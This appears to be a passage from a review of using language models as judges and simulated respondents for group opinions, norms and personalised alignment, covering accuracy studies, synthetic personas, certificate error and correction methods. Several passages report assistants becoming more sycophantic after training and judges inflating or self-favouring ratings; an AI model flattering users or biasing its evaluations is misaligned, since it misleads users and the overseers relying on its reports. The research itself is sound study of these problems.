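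The comparison favours the models, because the people gave their own opinions and weren't trying to guess the average. In an evenly split group, every member's yes or no is 50 points from the average, so a model that guesses 90 per cent is only 40 points off and does better than every member. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are partly reporting what society accepts, but this doesn't make the two tasks equivalent.

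A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed the problem by asking 320 people to estimate the average. Six models still clearly beat the average person. Many people gave all-or-nothing ratings even though the task was to estimate an average, but their mistakes differed from person to person, so the average of their estimates was much more accurate. The models repeated their mistakes from run to run and shared many of them, so averaging their estimates helped little. Combinations of people and models were the most accurate.

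In the formula, people have a high $V$ and a low $\gamma$, while models have a low $V$ but share errors. The errors of any two of the four models in the earlier study had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60. For instance, all four rated mumbling at the cinema as far less acceptable than people did, perhaps because people pictured someone trying not to disturb the audience. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Amin and colleagues likewise found that mixing models from different families gave modest gains and often did no better than the best single model.

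### Good averages with poor differences

A model can estimate a group's average well without knowing anything specific to the group, provided that other groups have similar views. Amin and colleagues therefore added a test of whether estimates follow the differences between groups. For each comment, they compared the real gap between two groups with the estimated gap,

$$\Delta^* = f^*(x,g_1) - f^*(x,g_2), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \hat{f}(x,g_1) - \hat{f}(x,g_2),$$

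and calculated the correlation between the two over all the comments. A judge that ignores the group's name always predicts a gap of zero, however accurate its averages are.

For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 when people guessed about their own group and 0.35 when they guessed about the other one. The best model, GPT-5.1 with moderate reasoning, scored 0.34, but 0.20 with more reasoning. For men and non-binary people, people's guesses about their own group scored 0.31, while three reasoning models scored between 0.05 and 0.08. For women and non-binary people, neither humans nor models did reliably better than chance. Amin and colleagues take this to mean that the two groups largely agree, although 15 non-binary raters per comment are too few to establish that.

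The researchers describe the result for men and non-binary people as a genuine human advantage, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Their reported p-values, from 0.020 to 0.030, match a one-sided test on 120 comments, and a two-sided test would put two of the three just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also tested 19 models, and GPT-5.1 with less reasoning did about as well as people. The evidence is clearer that no model tracked the gaps closely, even those that estimated averages very well.

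A much larger study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), shows the same contrast between countries. It used ratings of 150 scenarios by 25,422 people in 90 societies. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated each society's average rating of each scenario. Across the scenarios within a society, the estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.83 to 0.87. Across societies for a single scenario, the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correction for noise. The estimated differences between societies were also less than half their measured size, or about half with noise removed.

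These results are compatible because much of the variation between scenarios is common to all societies. If people everywhere think laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral, a judge that gave all 90 societies identical ratings would still rank the scenarios well within each one. The models shrank the differences between societies but exaggerated the differences between scenarios by a third or more, so they did not understate differences in general.

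GPT-5 estimated some cultural differences better than others. The correlation across societies between its estimates and people's ratings averaged 0.62 for scenarios about kissing and 0.07 for those about talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. None of the models recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. The poor match doesn't seem to be due to the human samples being mostly students, since telling GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

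Models may also be weak at estimating moral values. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models in a recent study tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other nations.

A judge can also estimate group averages well and still be skewed toward the majority. Suppose that half of each of two groups finds a comment toxic, and a judge predicts 60 per cent for one group and 70 per cent for the other. By the formula, its estimate is as accurate as the average of 25 labels for the first group and about six for the second. Both estimates are more accurate than the average of a handful of raters from the same group, yet the judge is much more accurate for the first group and predicts a ten-point gap that doesn't exist.

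The results differ from earlier findings partly because the judges were asked a different question. Occhipinti and colleagues had judges rate a text as a member of the group would, whereas Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage, the method that did best in Meister and colleagues' tests. Amin and colleagues also reduced a five-point toxicity scale to two ratings. With two possible answers, the average determines the whole distribution of responses, which it would not do on the five-point scale.

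### Where the advantage applies

The evidence best supports using a model when a developer needs a large group's average rating of each text and the alternative is a few raters or guesses from people outside the group. Ranking comments for human review is a good example. A developer has less reason to trust the model to show whether two groups disagree, even if its estimate for each group would be more accurate than one from several raters.

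The advantage can also disappear when the developer averages over many texts. One woman's label is a poor estimate of how women in general would judge a comment. But if a different woman labelled each of the 120 comments, the average of those labels would estimate the overall share of toxic judgments with a standard error of less than five percentage points. Gemma's ten-point bias after tuning would remain however many comments it judged. A model can therefore be less accurate than these raters on the whole set, even if it is more accurate than a single rater on each comment.

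Amin and colleagues advise against relying on models for small or combined groups. In DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with more than 100 safety ratings each, all 16 models became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models' errors shrank as the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men and then to those men with no more than a high-school education. Smaller groups also have fewer raters, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos found no extra difficulty for rare combinations after accounting for this. The advice is still sensible, because a developer with few answers from a group can't easily check the model's bias.

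Amin and colleagues say that some high-stakes decisions need the direct participation of those affected to be legitimate, even where a model would estimate their average opinion more accurately. They also warn that a model with a stable bias could spread the same misrepresentation wherever developers use it. Checking the model's consistency won't reveal the bias, because a biased model can be as consistent as an accurate one. Developers need some answers from the group to find the bias, and those answers can also help correct it. When budgets were limited, Duan and colleagues got their best estimates by combining many cheap guesses from outsiders with one to three direct labels per comment.

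## What a model judge can certify about personalised and pluralistic alignment

A developer who has built an assistant for many kinds of people wants to claim, for example, that most people in every group prefer the new version. Such a claim works as a certificate, because customers and colleagues rely on it without repeating the test. A model judge can produce the figures behind it in hours, and much research now depends on judges for this. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* surveys 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 conference on language technology. Seventeen used model judges, but only ten of those checked the judge's reliability, and two of the 31 tested a system on the people it was meant for.

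### Synthetic users

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *PERSONA* that a dataset of human ratings covers only the answers people saw, so a developer can't use it to learn what the same people think of a new model's answers. To get around this, they built 1,586 synthetic Americans that could rate any model's answers.

1. They sampled demographic facts from census records of real people and added personality scores and values. GPT-4 discarded about 8.5 per cent of the profiles as inconsistent and filled in open-ended parts such as lifestyle.
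2. They took 3,868 questions that real people had asked chatbots, keeping only those that GPT-4 classed as controversial.
3. For a randomly chosen persona and question, GPT-4 wrote one answer without seeing the persona, then rewrote it to suit the persona.
4. They assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two, it agreed 96 per cent of the time.

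This produced 317,200 pairs of answers. To check GPT-4's role-playing, the researchers recruited 80 people to each imitate one of 20 personas. Agreement between GPT-4 and these people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when perfect), was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the participants were also role-playing, the check shows that GPT-4 and strangers draw similar conclusions from a profile, but not what someone with that profile would choose.

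The simulated users in *PersonalLLM* (2024) have no biography at all. Each is a weighted sum of ten reward models, which are models trained to score answers as human raters would:

$$R_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}R_1(x,y) + w_{u,2}R_2(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,10}R_{10}(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and the random weights $w$ vary by user. This avoids stereotypes about named groups, and it can test whether a method adapts to users who disagree with each other. But if all ten reward models score one answer above another, every user with positive weights does too. A preference that none of the ten has learned can't appear, and no user represents a real group.

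GPT-4 is obsolete, but researchers still generate preferences from personas. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes a system that rewrites fact-checking explanations for different readers. The researchers trained it on preferences that language models generated from reader profiles, which avoided the cost of collecting them from people. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* also proposes a way to generate preference labels from personas at scale.

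In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Persona-judge* (2025), judging is part of writing the reply. One model drafts the reply in small pieces to suit one preference. A second model, given another preference, accepts or rejects each piece, so its errors change what the user reads.

Many researchers also do not specify whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 43 per cent aimed at an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35 per cent explicitly discussed representativeness.

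### What the human checks cover

Researchers who publish benchmarks now often compare the judge with human raters. The agreement can look very high, but what it means depends on who the raters were and what they had to decide.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested whether assistants use what they have learned about a user. For example, a user might mention a peanut allergy in an email they want polished, then later ask for a Thai dish. One test measures whether the assistant can recall the allergy, and another whether its recommendation takes it into account. A GPT-5 judge assesses the recommendation by deciding whether it reflects the preference better than a reply from the same assistant with no memory of the user. The best of 16 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall.

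*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite mistake, applying a preference where it doesn't belong. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm doesn't want it when asking for something to fall asleep to. People recognised when a stored preference was irrelevant 86 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 38 per cent for the four models tested. A GPT-4.1 judge then rated the severity of the errors in the models' replies.

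Three other works use broader criteria. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) introduces URS Bench, in which a judge picks the more personalised and useful of two replies for a given profile. The judge in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) scores replies against a rubric written for each user. *Puda* (2026) examines how much personalisation worsens when a system has less of a user's data.

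| | Human raters | What they judged | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, Ma and Chersoni | Three annotators | Whether a reply recalled or reflected a preference | Kappa 0.91 and 0.84 |
| Feng, Gan and colleagues | Two annotators | How serious the errors were, under the judge's own guidelines | Weighted kappa 0.87 |
| URS Bench | Nine computer science students | Which reply suited a profile better | 90 per cent |
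| *Personalized RewardBench* | Human annotators | How well replies met a personalised rubric | 97.5 per cent |
| *Puda* | Eight people | Match with preferences, grounding and serendipity | Correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 |

The four highest figures come from tasks in which raters compared a reply with a preference, profile, rubric or set of detailed guidelines. The judge did the same task with the same material. The agreement between judge and raters is good evidence that a judge can tell whether a reply applies a stated preference, which is useful for detecting when an assistant forgets a user's allergies. However, many of the users were invented, and nobody asked the real ones whether they were satisfied.

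How well a response matches a person's profile can differ a good deal from how satisfied the person is with it. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, an AI research assistant inferred a profile from papers a researcher had chosen, then proposed ways to tailor its report. In tests with synthetic researchers, a judge that saw their papers preferred the personalised proposals to generic ones 91 to 95 per cent of the time, but five real participants who tried an early version liked the two kinds about equally.

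The team then interviewed 21 researchers about a later version. The researchers were satisfied with 73 per cent of its profiles, proposals and reports, and their complaints about the rest revealed nine common faults that the automated measures had missed. The most frequent complaint about the proposals was that they were too narrow, which a judge looking for a match with the researcher's interests could easily count as a strength.

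### Tests with real people's choices

Two large datasets record what people themselves chose. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people, who rated the replies and described their backgrounds and values. It includes census-representative samples from Britain and the United States, but all the participants were English-speaking crowd workers. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is larger and multilingual, with about 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries. It is meant to capture preferences that models can't learn from standard data, though the paper does not recommend that a model follow every preference it can represent.

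As Castricato and colleagues objected, these ratings can't directly evaluate a new assistant, but a developer can still use them to test the judge by having it predict choices people have already made.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk with four assistants without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was trained further on all participants' PRISM ratings, and the third on only the ratings of the participant it was talking to. The fourth was given a description of the participant in its prompt. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographics and their own statements about their values and what they wanted from AI.

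Averaged over everyone, the simulated users reproduced the assistants' popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. They were much worse at identifying each person's favourite, getting it right in 40 per cent of trials when they ranked the person's real conversations and in 32 per cent when they held conversations of their own. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People's own ratings and rankings gave the same favourite in 69 per cent of trials.

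The high correlations support using simulated users to find large differences between systems, but they are based on only four assistants. The trained assistants also wrote longer replies, which people and simulated users favoured to a similar degree. Controlling for length removed much of the trained assistants' advantage among real people, so simulated users may have reproduced part of the ranking just by favouring long replies.

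For personalised alignment, the most relevant comparison is between the assistant fitted to each person and the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. People rated the personalised assistant only about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the simulated users who ranked the real conversations put the two assistants in the wrong order. These simulated users could detect that extra training helped but not whether fitting the assistant to each person added anything.

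The assistants were also more sycophantic and stated firmer opinions with simulated users than with real ones. The simulated users favoured generic subjects such as remote work, while real people brought up abortion and Israel–Palestine. A certificate based on simulated conversations may therefore provide little evidence about the conversations in which groups disagree most.

Even real preferences are an imperfect measure of how well an assistant serves people. Kirk and colleagues found that the extra training made assistants more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and that people rated replies with these traits more highly. An accurate judge would certify such an assistant as preferred, whether or not it was good for its users over several years.

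### How judge error enters a certificate

Suppose a developer has a model judge compare an old and a new assistant on behalf of two groups. Let $p$ be the share of a group that really prefers the new assistant. The judge detects a share $s$ of those preferences, and a share $t$ of the preferences for the old one. The share it reports as preferring the new assistant is then

$$r = ps + (1-p)(1-t).$$

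The second term counts people the judge assigns to the new assistant even though they prefer the old one. In this invented case, the minority makes up a tenth of users.

| | Minority (%) | Majority (%) | All users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really prefer the new assistant | 45 | 60 | 58.5 |
| Preferences for the new assistant detected | 75 | 80 | |
| Preferences for the old assistant detected | 45 | 80 | |
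| Reported as preferring the new assistant | 64 | 56 | 56.8 |
| Judge agrees with the user | 58.5 | 80 | 77.9 |

For the minority, the reported share is 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.55, or 64 per cent. The developer would certify that most people in both groups prefer the new assistant, although most of the minority prefer the old one. The judge's results also reverse the difference between the groups, showing support as eight points higher in the minority when it is really 15 points lower.

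The overall figures don't show this error. The judge agrees with about 78 per cent of users and underestimates support among all users by less than two percentage points. Running more comparisons wouldn't correct the error. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the minority would run from about 63 to 65 per cent, while the true figure is 45.

With the minority's error rates, the formula simplifies to $r = 0.55 + 0.20p$. The judge would report 55 per cent support if nobody in the group preferred the new assistant and 75 per cent if everybody did, so the new assistant would appear to have majority support whatever the group actually preferred.

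The judge's errors about the majority are less harmful because they are equally common in both directions. They pull the result towards 50 per cent, turning 60 into 56, but they can't move it past 50 if the judge is right more than half the time in each direction. A developer should therefore worry most about errors that favour one assistant.

Such errors are plausible when the new assistant is the personalised one. In *APM* (2026), researchers told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A judge's rating of how personalised the replies were rose by 369 per cent, to 8.9 on a ten-point scale. Model judges also gave inflated ratings to adapted answers in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. A judge with this bias would detect most preferences for the new assistant and miss many for the old one, as in the example. If the judge is also less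 accurate for the minority, the certificate will be least reliable for that group, which it is meant to protect.

The order of the answers can have the same effect. When Kirk and colleagues' simulated users held their own conversations, the assistant listed first won 45 per cent of trials and the one listed last won 7 per cent. Real people slightly preferred the last position. A developer can randomise the order, which spreads the errors across both assistants. A judge's errors about a group have no equally simple remedy. Measuring $s$ and $t$ for the minority requires answers from its members, which can then be used to correct the estimate.

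### When one model plays every part

In the example, a comparison with the minority's own answers would expose the error. Some tests don't allow that comparison, because a single model produces everything the developer could compare. In the test by Castricato and colleagues, GPT-4 completed the personas, wrote both answers and judged between them. The 96 per cent agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 can recognise which of its own answers it adapted to a persona, but agreement could be just as high if GPT-4 were wrong about the people described.

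The Anthropic model in Durmus and colleagues' tests greatly overstated Russians' disapproval of sex between unmarried adults. If it wrote the opinions of a Russian persona, adapted an answer to them and then judged the result, it would probably write a disapproving answer and prefer it, and this consistency would look like successful personalisation.

Asking outsiders to imitate the persona doesn't solve this, because they may be mistaken about the group in the same ways as the model. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models' portrayals of a group often resemble outsiders' portrayals of it.

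Circularity does less damage when the test has a fixed answer. Feng, Ma and Chersoni used GPT-5 to write most of their material and judge the replies, but each preference was set in advance and other models wrote the replies. A judge checking whether a reply accounts for a peanut allergy has little need to guess what people with peanut allergies are like, though its verdicts can still reflect GPT-5's idea of a considerate reply. Feng, Gan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate scenarios and judge replies, including its own, but people checked more than 1,000 items and initially agreed on 92 per cent of them.

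A model can also favour its own style. Across the five models in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, those that mentioned facts about the user more often also gave such mentions higher scores when judging (a correlation of 0.90). Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned such facts least often, in 5 per cent of replies, and was the only judge that clearly marked replies down for mentioning them. Five models is a very small sample, but the pattern is a good reason not to let a model judge replies from its own family.

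Switching judges helps only if the new judge makes different errors. When people and models labelled which facts about a user were relevant to a request, the average kappa was 0.60 between two models and 0.30 between a model and a person. Each person marked about 20 per cent of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 per cent.

### What each kind of pluralism requires

A judge needs to know different things to certify each of the three senses of pluralistic alignment. To certify that a reply is pluralistic in the Overton sense, meaning that it includes every reasonable view, the judge needs to know which views have substantial support, so it needs at least a rough idea of each group's response distribution. Within-group flattening makes that difficult, because the judge is most likely to leave out views held by a minority within the group. If the chatbot leaves out the same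 view, the judge won't detect the omission.

The judge's job is easier if it is given the list of views. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) reports that the PERSPECTRA benchmark tests whether models can identify arguments for and against a position, using correct answers taken from structured debates. A developer could similarly take the list of views from a survey with open questions and have the judge check only whether each one appears in the reply. That is close to the reading tasks on which judges agree well with people.

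The requirements for a steerable certificate depend on who defines the viewpoint. If the user has stated a preference, the judge only has to check whether the reply follows it, and needs none of the four targets. If the system must infer the user's tastes, the judge has to predict one person's answer, which current judges do poorly. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes one such system, which builds a persona from someone's earlier choices.

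If a reply is meant to reflect a group's viewpoint, an accurate estimate of the group's average may be enough to show that the typical member would approve of it. Models sometimes estimate such averages better than a few human raters do. The judge must also estimate the difference between groups accurately to show that steering towards women rather than men changes the reply in the right way. The evidence that models can do this is much weaker.

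A distributional certificate needs the full response distribution for each population. If a recent survey already provides it, the developer can compare the chatbot's answers with the survey and doesn't need a judge to represent anyone. Without a survey, the judge's error limits what the certificate can promise. Total variation distance obeys the inequality

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{chatbot},\text{group}) \le \mathrm{TV}(\text{chatbot},\text{judge}) + \mathrm{TV}(\text{judge},\text{group}).$$

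GPT-4o-mini's average error for broad groups in the American surveys was 0.21. If a judge's distribution is that far from a group's, a chatbot that matches the judge perfectly is also 0.21 from the group. A certificate could be quite informative if the judge's error were about 0.06, as it was for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 in the test on European populations. But these errors are averages over many questions, so the developer doesn't know whether the judge's error on a new question is typical.

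### Prediction without participation

A claim about what a group prefers can be a measurement or a forecast. Recht (2026) distinguishes the two in *Frontiers in Making up People*. A forecast predicts something that people will be able to count, such as votes for a candidate. A measurement is meant to quantify something that exists now, such as public opinion, which is much harder to define. Forecasters can predict an election without talking to voters, and many rely on economic growth and the president's approval rating. Even an accurate forecast of this kind doesn't measure opinion.

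Recht is puzzled by the enthusiasm for simulated respondents but accepts that language models are excellent at prediction. One example is new work by Eva Vivalt, in which models predicted the results of economists' registered randomised trials with surprising accuracy. Recht thinks the disputes are about measurement and what the results mean.

This distinction is useful for certificates. "Sixty per cent of this group will choose the new assistant when we offer both" is a forecast that the developer can check after the launch. A judge deserves some trust if its earlier forecasts for the same group came true. "Sixty per cent of this group prefer the new assistant" sounds like a measurement, although nobody in the group has tried the assistant.

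Human measurements of preference are unstable too, which is a fair reason not to treat a single survey as the truth. Kirk and colleagues identified each person's favourite assistant in several ways, including rankings, ratings and willingness to pay. Any two methods agreed about 65 per cent of the time on average. Measures of what people did, such as which assistant they spoke to first, agreed with their stated preferences only 30 to 39 per cent of the time. Defenders of simulation can cite this instability, but it doesn't make the judge's figure a better measurement, because a developer would still have to decide which human measure the judge should match.

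A correct forecast also doesn't settle whether anyone should have asked the group. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a benefit, and eight mentioned more diverse data. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models could overcome many practical problems, such as false statements, outdated attitudes and poor coverage of minority views, but argue that three conflicts would remain however good the models became.

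- *Representation*: people's interests should be present in the process, which should respond when their views change. A simulation provides no way for them to correct it.
- *Inclusion*: taking part gives people some power. They can refuse, withhold their data, complain or report misconduct, and a simulated participant can do none of these on their behalf.
- *Understanding*: researchers interpret a person's answer partly by imagining themselves in that person's place. If an alien walked into a laboratory and pressed "2" on a rating scale, they couldn't tell whether it was expressing a preference.

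*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) raises the related objection that treating a model as a participant confuses a tool for simulating language with a person.

Of the three arguments, the one about inclusion bears most strongly on certificates, because making a judge more accurate does not answer it. It has less force when the alternative is a crowd worker who compares two replies for a small payment and never hears what happened to the result. Agnew and colleagues also criticise token participation, but they maintain that even people who label data have rights that a simulation lacks. The concern about representation is partly factual, since a judge might report a group's average opinion more accurately than one or two of its members could, as Amin and colleagues found for some models.

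Outdated attitudes may also be a smaller problem than they seem. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This result covers only people who returned to the study and only one kind of preference.

Developers test far more versions of a product than people could review, so *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* treats automated tests as necessary but insufficient. A judge can reject bad versions before people evaluate the rest. This use is easier to defend than a public claim that a minority approves of the product, because people still make the final decision.

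Agnew and colleagues do not rule out every form of substitution, but they suggest that the people being simulated should help set the agenda, monitor whether the simulation expresses their concerns and be able to object. PRISM participants seem to want a similar say in personalisation. They gave an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to methods that rely on their own ratings and stated preferences, and 53 to methods that infer what they want from sources such as demographics or chat history.

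## Checking and correcting a judge with answers from the group

A developer who suspects that a judge misrepresents a group's preferences can ask some of the group's members the same questions. The developer can then use their answers to train the judge, test whether it is good enough to replace a human rater, or correct the figures it produces. The same answers shouldn't be used for both training and checking, because a judge usually does better on answers it has trained on than on new ones. A developer with only a few hundred answers therefore has to decide how best to use them.

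### Training on survey answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models on SubPOP, a dataset they built from Pew surveys. Its training part covers 3,229 questions and gives the share of each of 22 American groups that chose each answer. If $P_g$ is a group's response distribution and $Q_g$ the model's, the training reduces

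$$D = \sum_y P_g(y)\,\log\frac{P_g(y)}{Q_g(y)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions match. A model gains nothing by giving everyone the majority answer, so this method avoids the incentive behind the consensus collapse that Ziaei found after fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys outside the training data. The average earth mover's distance from people's answers fell from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama 3 70B. An uninformed guess that gives every option an equal share would score 0.178, and resampling the human respondents gives a noise floor of 0.031. The smaller model went from almost no better than the uninformed guess to about halfway between it and the noise floor. The models improved by similar amounts on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

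Groups absent from the training data gained almost as much as those in it. Training Llama 2 7B closed, on average, 47 per cent of the gap between the original error and the noise floor for the 22 training groups, and 45 per cent for four age groups left out of training. Among those four, people under 30 gained the most (55 per cent) and people aged 50 to 64 the least (38 per cent). The error was still largest for people aged 65 and over, out of the 19 groups that Suh and colleagues list by age, education, ideology and party.

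Training also made the model respond better to the group's name. Before training, naming an education group more similar to the target group didn't reliably bring the predictions closer to the target group's answers. After training it did, even for education levels that were not in the training data. Suh and colleagues compared their models with equal shares, prompting and an earlier method that combines several models, but not with the overall average, so it is unclear whether the trained models would beat that average. More data would help only slowly. A quarter of the dataset produced about three quarters of the gain, and the researchers estimate that reducing one model's error from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data as they had.

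Tan and colleagues used a simpler target in their Singapore study, the most common answer in each group. They took World Values Survey answers from 2,012 people, trained seven open models on 50 groups, and tested them on 48 others that combined attributes in new ways, such as ethnicity with religion. Average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 62.4 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 without this training. The gain was 3 points for Phi-4-mini and 36 points for Sailor2, a model built for South-East Asian languages.

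This test was much easier than Suh and colleagues' because only the groups were new. All 214 questions had appeared in training with other groups' answers, and many people belonged to both a training group and a test group. On 49 of the questions, every group had the same most common answer. A model could therefore have improved a lot just by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each question.

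The table shows some of the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, with accuracy averaged over the seven models.

| | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay, 55–64 | 39.7 | 55.2 | 15.5 |
| Indian, 45–54 | 43.4 | 59.3 | 15.9 |
| Chinese, 16–24 | 48.9 | 65.3 | 16.4 |
| Chinese, 25–34 | 48.5 | 67.7 | 19.2 |
| Malay, 25–34 | 41.2 | 61.9 | 20.7 |

Accuracy for Malay people aged 55 to 64 was the second lowest before training, rose least and ended up lowest. The survey included only 46 of them, so their most common answer to some questions may have been due to chance. But low initial accuracy did not always mean a small gain. Among groups defined by ethnicity and religion, accuracy for Indian Hindus started third lowest and rose most, by 22.6 points.

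Tan and colleagues also measured how far each wrong answer was from the right one, and report that training widened the disparity between groups on this measure. They calculate disparity in relative terms, dividing the gap between the best and worst groups by the worst group's error. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the average error ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 before training and from 0.145 to 0.215 afterwards, so the absolute gap narrowed slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070. The error fell for every group, but it fell more for Chinese people aged 25 to 34 (39 per cent) than for Malay people aged 55 to 64 (31 per cent).

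### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

A common test of a judge is how often it agrees with the majority of human raters. The result is hard to interpret because individual raters also disagree with the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the judge with a person doing the same job. The test needs at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

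1. Leave out one person and measure how well that person's label for each item agrees with the other people's labels.
2. Measure how well the judge's label agrees with those same labels.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, $\rho_J$, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge, $\rho_H$. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho_J$ is significantly greater than $\rho_H - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the extra cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
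5. Repeat this for each person and adjust for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance lets a judge pass even if it is slightly worse than the people. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the left-out person is closer to the others on 22, the judge is closer on 18, and they tie on 60. Then $\rho_H$ is 0.82 and $\rho_J$ is 0.78. The judge wins against this person with the allowance for experts but not with the one for crowd workers.

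Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. But models that passed on one kind of judgment often failed on another. In one dataset, people and models rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. Every model passed on sensitivity, but they all failed on the same four of the other nine qualities.

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets the best possible score by always giving the raters' majority label. The test therefore rewards skew toward the majority when the pool of raters mixes groups. *AltRA-Test* reports simulations of this problem with a related test, which replaces one of three human ratings of each item with the judge's and checks whether agreement falls too far. A judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, but when that group dominated the pool, a judge that followed the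 smaller group rarely did, so a judge could fail because it represented the minority well.

Running the test separately for each group solves this problem, because it compares the judge only with raters from that group. However, it requires more labels: 1,500 instead of 300 for five groups with three raters each and 100 items. Calderon and colleagues advise adjusting for all 15 comparisons together and reporting how many groups the judge passes in. In *AltRA-Test*, three judges passed overall but failed for Latinx raters when the groups were tested separately.

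When a judge is tested in many groups, even a good one is also likely to fail in at least one by chance. In the simulations, a judge that was more accurate than the human raters passed 88 per cent of the time with 100 items and 98 per cent with 200. If it had to pass in 13 groups and the results were independent, it would pass in all of them only 19 per cent of the time with 100 items and 77 per cent with 200. A developer should therefore collect more labels from a group in which the judge fails before concluding that the judge misrepresents it.

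Even a separate test can pass a judge that hides disagreement within a group. Suppose that 60 per cent of a group chooses A on every item, that members choose independently of one another, and that the judge always says A. With three raters, one of whom is left out, the judge would match the other two better than the left-out person does on about 14 items in 100, worse on about six, and equally well on the rest. The judge would pass easily, even though its answers would make the group look unanimous.

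The warning sign in this case is that the raters agree no more than chance would predict. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report agreement between raters for this reason, and *AltRA-Test* recommends testing a judge only if that agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2. *AltRA-Test* also offers a stricter version of its test, which a judge fails if it makes the ratings too uniform.

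### Correcting the judge's average

A pass doesn't tell a developer what share of a group prefers a new assistant. Prediction-powered inference estimates that share by measuring the judge's average error on a small sample and removing it from the judge's result on a large one. The developer collects answers from $n$ members of the group and has the judge predict them. The judge also makes predictions for a much larger number of cases, $N$, that have no human answers. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give a general form of the estimate, which we can write as

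$$\hat{\theta} = \lambda\,\bar{J}_N + \left(\bar{H}_n - \lambda\,\bar{J}_n\right).$$

Here $\bar{J}_N$ is the judge's average on the large sample, while $\bar{H}_n$ and $\bar{J}_n$ are the people's and the judge's averages on the small one. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the formula is the plain correction, which adds the average human-minus-judge gap from the small sample to $\bar{J}_N$. It reduces to the human average $\bar{H}_n$ when $\lambda$ is 0.

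In the two-group example, the judge reported that 64 per cent of the minority preferred the new assistant, when the true figure was 45. Human answers in that group average 19 points below the judge's, so the correction lowers the estimate to 45. In the majority, human answers average 4 points above the judge's, so the correction raises the estimate from 56 per cent to 60. The correction also restores the right order of the two groups, with support for the new assistant higher in the majority.

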